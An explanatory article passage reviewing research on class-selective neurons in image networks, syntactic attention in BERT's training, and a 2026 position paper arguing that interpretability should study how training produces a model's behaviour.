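A network could reduce the penalty by moving information from single neurons to combinations of neurons, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective linear combinations. These also became less selective under the penalty, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed.

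In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied the course of training to find out why networks develop selective neurons if they need so few of them. They trained ResNet-50, which has four successive groups of layers, on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training data). Neuron selectivity rose sharply in all four groups during the first epoch. In the first three groups, it then fell quickly over the next few epochs and slowly levelled off, while in the last group it stayed high.

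Ablations fitted this pattern. In the first three groups of the finished network, removing the most selective neurons first did less damage than removing neurons in random order. In the last group it did more damage, as expected for layers close to the final decision. When Ranadive and colleagues repeated the ablations on earlier checkpoints, selective neurons in the first and third groups mattered more in the early epochs than later, while the trend in the second group was less clear. Even in the early epochs, however, removing neurons at random did more damage than removing the selective ones first.

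They then penalised neuron selectivity in the first three groups, using Leavitt and Morcos's method with α at −20. The network did significantly worse throughout training when the penalty was on from the start, but almost as well as a normal network when the penalty began at epoch 5. In further runs, starting the penalty after just one epoch was also nearly harmless. At α = −1, the starting point made little difference.

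Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective neurons in the early and middle layers are a vestige of a critical period. "Vestige" seems right, since the neurons persist although the network hardly needs them by the end of training. "Critical" is less certain, because when the researchers penalized selectivity for only the first few epochs, the network recovered, although this took more than 20 epochs. Training suffered lasting harm only when the penalty covered both the early and later epochs, so the network could do without selective neurons in either period if it was free to develop them in the other.

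Why the burst helps is still unknown. In the first epochs, the representations of early and late layers were unusually similar. The researchers speculate that the network is close to linear at this stage, and that late layers use crude class signals from the early layers as a shortcut. Increasing neuron selectivity further in the early epochs did not help.

Biderman and colleagues summarise this research more strongly in their 2026 position paper, writing that selective neurons "were revealed to damage model performance" and that the vestigial explanation accounts for this. Saphra, a co-author, made a similar claim in a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, saying that preventing highly selective neurons from developing improves performance.

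Leavitt and Morcos found that reducing neuron selectivity improved only one of their three networks. In the other two, selectivity was mostly unnecessary, but reducing it brought no gain. Raising selectivity above its natural level did harm much more consistently. The ResNet-50 results are also evidence against the claim that selectivity is generally harmful, because strongly suppressing it from the start made that network worse. Ranadive and colleagues also mention a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos, in which higher selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks but less robust to natural distortions of the image.

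The position paper also calls these neurons monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one thing, but the index measures something narrower. A neuron that responded only to wheels would be monosemantic but would score low, because cars, bicycles and lorries all have wheels. Both experimental papers warn that their results may not hold outside image classification, so those results don't establish that the sentiment neuron or the plural detectors in pythia-1b are vestigial.

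### Syntactic attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues ran comparable experiments on the language model BERT. Earlier studies of finished models had found attention heads that specialise in grammatical links, such as the one between a verb and its object, and had shown that removing these heads did more damage than removing others. Chen and colleagues called this specialisation *syntactic attention structure* and asked whether BERT needs it to learn grammar.

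To measure it, they looked at how much attention each word gives to and receives from every other word in a head, and took the word with the highest value as its grammatical partner. They used the most accurate head for each type of link, and the score is the share of partners identified correctly. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence with "himself". A model is right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

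They defined a sudden change in a measure f as the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

For example, if a score is 20% at step 10,000, 22% at step 15,000 and 40% at step 20,000, it rises by 2 points and then by 18, so the value at step 15,000 is 18 − 2 = 16 points.

In all three training runs, BERT's prediction error dropped steeply over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. The attention score jumped at the start of this drop and then levelled off, and grammatical ability jumped soon afterwards. Both jumps remained when the researchers used continuous measures instead of counting right and wrong answers. This order suggests that syntactic attention was a precondition for the grammatical ability.

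Across the 25 finished MultiBERTs, however, Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the attention score and either grammatical ability or prediction error. (The R² values they report, −2821 and −317, are hard to interpret, because a line fitted to the same points can't have an R² below zero.) A researcher who had only these models might conclude that syntactic attention is a side effect.

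Both observations could be true if a model needs a certain amount of syntactic attention and gains nothing from more. If all 25 models had enough, the differences between them wouldn't matter. This explanation has some support, because when Chen and colleagues encouraged syntactic attention, grammatical ability jumped before the attention score had finished rising.

To test for causation, they changed the loss that BERT minimises in training:

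loss = prediction loss + λ Σ γ(i, j)

The sum covers every pair of words in the text that an automatic parser marked as grammatically linked. γ(i, j) is the highest attention from word i to word j in any head of any layer, plus the highest from j to i. If these values are 0.7 and 0.2 for "old" and "guard", γ is 0.9. With λ at 0.001, this pair adds 0.0009 to the loss, and 400 such pairs add 0.36. A positive λ therefore suppresses syntactic attention, and a negative one promotes it.

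These are the averages over three seeds:

| Syntactic attention in training | Prediction loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 steps | Prediction loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

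When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention throughout training, the jump in grammatical ability never came. They conclude that this structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. But the suppressed model still had some grammatical ability. On BLiMP, where guessing would give 50%, it scored 17 points above chance at 100,000 steps, compared with 24 for the normal model. At 300,000 steps it scored 12 points above chance, compared with 25, with standard errors of 5 points for both models. Chen and colleagues say that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it has missed.

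Promoting syntactic attention throughout training left BLiMP scores about the same but raised the prediction loss even more than suppressing it did. Promoting it also lowered the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 0.74 to 0.59 at 100,000 steps.

The structure also seems to compete with another way of predicting words. In the suppressed model, the prediction loss began to fall suddenly at about step 6,000, earlier than in the normal one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the suppressed model was learning to use words from a wider context, regardless of grammar. It improved at predicting a hidden word from long stretches of text before it improved at doing so from short ones, and its attention depended less on how close words were.

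This led them to suppress syntactic attention only briefly. After 3,000 steps of suppression, the structure formed sooner and more strongly than in a normal run. The model had a slightly lower prediction loss at 100,000 steps, but its advantages on GLUE and BLiMP were not significant. The researchers chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss at that point among the durations they tried, which probably exaggerates the benefit a little. By 300,000 steps, the losses were equal and the remaining differences in quality were not significant.

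Longer suppression did lasting harm. If it continued beyond the sudden fall at about step 6,000, syntactic attention no longer appeared abruptly afterwards. Models turned out worst when suppression ended during that fall.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the penalty may suppress more than syntax. Grammatical partners are often neighbouring words that occur together frequently, as in "football match". A model that can't attend to them loses useful clues even if it has learned no grammar. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have changed something closely associated with syntactic attention rather than syntactic attention itself, but they point out that grammatical ability consistently appeared after syntactic attention even when they shifted its timing. A further control would penalise attention to words that are equally close and occur together equally often but have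 no grammatical link. If that reduced the model's grammatical ability less, the case for syntax would be stronger.

### Should researchers study training instead?

In June 2026, Biderman and colleagues argued that a science of AI must explain why training produces a behaviour, not only describe the finished model. They set three increasingly difficult goals: to predict a model's properties before training ends, to correct training as it happens, and to design training that reliably gives the desired result. They cited progress on memorisation, where checkpoints from partway through training were better than smaller finished models at predicting what a large model would memorise, though the predictions were not yet good enough.

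They also describe recent studies in which training history changes or supports the interpretation of a finished model. One concerns *induction heads*, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that these heads form at the same time as models get better at learning from examples in a prompt. According to Biderman and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise it in their weights. An induction head in a finished model may therefore matter less for some tasks than it did earlier in training.

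Other studies support Saphra's account of early training. Chang and Bergen (2025) found that language models develop a small subnetwork early on that predicts each word from the previous one. Michaelov and colleagues (2025) found that predictions first follow the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples. The checkpoints of pythia-1b show that the model already chose the right verbs before the layer-13 head took over, which contradicts a natural interpretation of the finished model alone.

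Checkpoints can also confirm a conclusion drawn from finished models. Saphra, who studied the two clusters of fine-tuned models with Juneja and colleagues, writes in The Gradient that they worried one cluster might be an earlier stage of the other, which would have meant only that some runs were slower. They ruled this out because some models stayed in the smaller cluster during further training.

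Defenders of static analysis can point out that a model's output depends only on its current weights and input. If swapping a head's activations between two sentences changes the verb, the head affects the verb, whatever its history. Saphra largely accepts this. In the interview with Quanta Magazine, she distinguishes *how* a model works, which people usually study at the end of training, from *why* it works that way. She thinks the second question matters for predicting a model's future behavior. Studying training can also help explain how a model works, by revealing an older mechanism that researchers can then look for in the finished model.

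Biderman and colleagues discuss the more practical objections that AI doesn't need deeper theory as long as systems keep improving, and that safety can't wait for such theory. They accept that quick fixes after training are often necessary, but argue that these fixes tend to be brittle and don't help prevent the next failure.

A more immediate obstacle is that checkpoints are often unavailable. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely release them, even when they give some access to a model's internals, and that the chance to compare several training runs of a large model is rarer still. Only five of the 25 MultiBERTs have published checkpoints, and these were too far apart for Chen and colleagues to time the jump in syntactic attention. The checkpoints saved from their own normal runs were also too sparse to show whether BERT learned to use contexts of different lengths all at once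 or in quick succession.

Even with frequent checkpoints, researchers can miss a change if they track only the loss averaged over all examples. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), whom Biderman and colleagues cite, found that a smooth overall loss curve can hide sudden gains in particular skills, which become visible only when researchers separate the training examples by type.

Even a complete record of training provides only correlational evidence, as Saphra acknowledges in The Gradient. Two structures may appear together because one produced the other, or because both depend on a third. Penalizing a structure during training, as in the experiments on selective neurons and syntactic attention, can help separate these cases, but each penalty setting requires new training runs. This is practical for BERT or ResNet-50, but few groups could do it for the largest language models.
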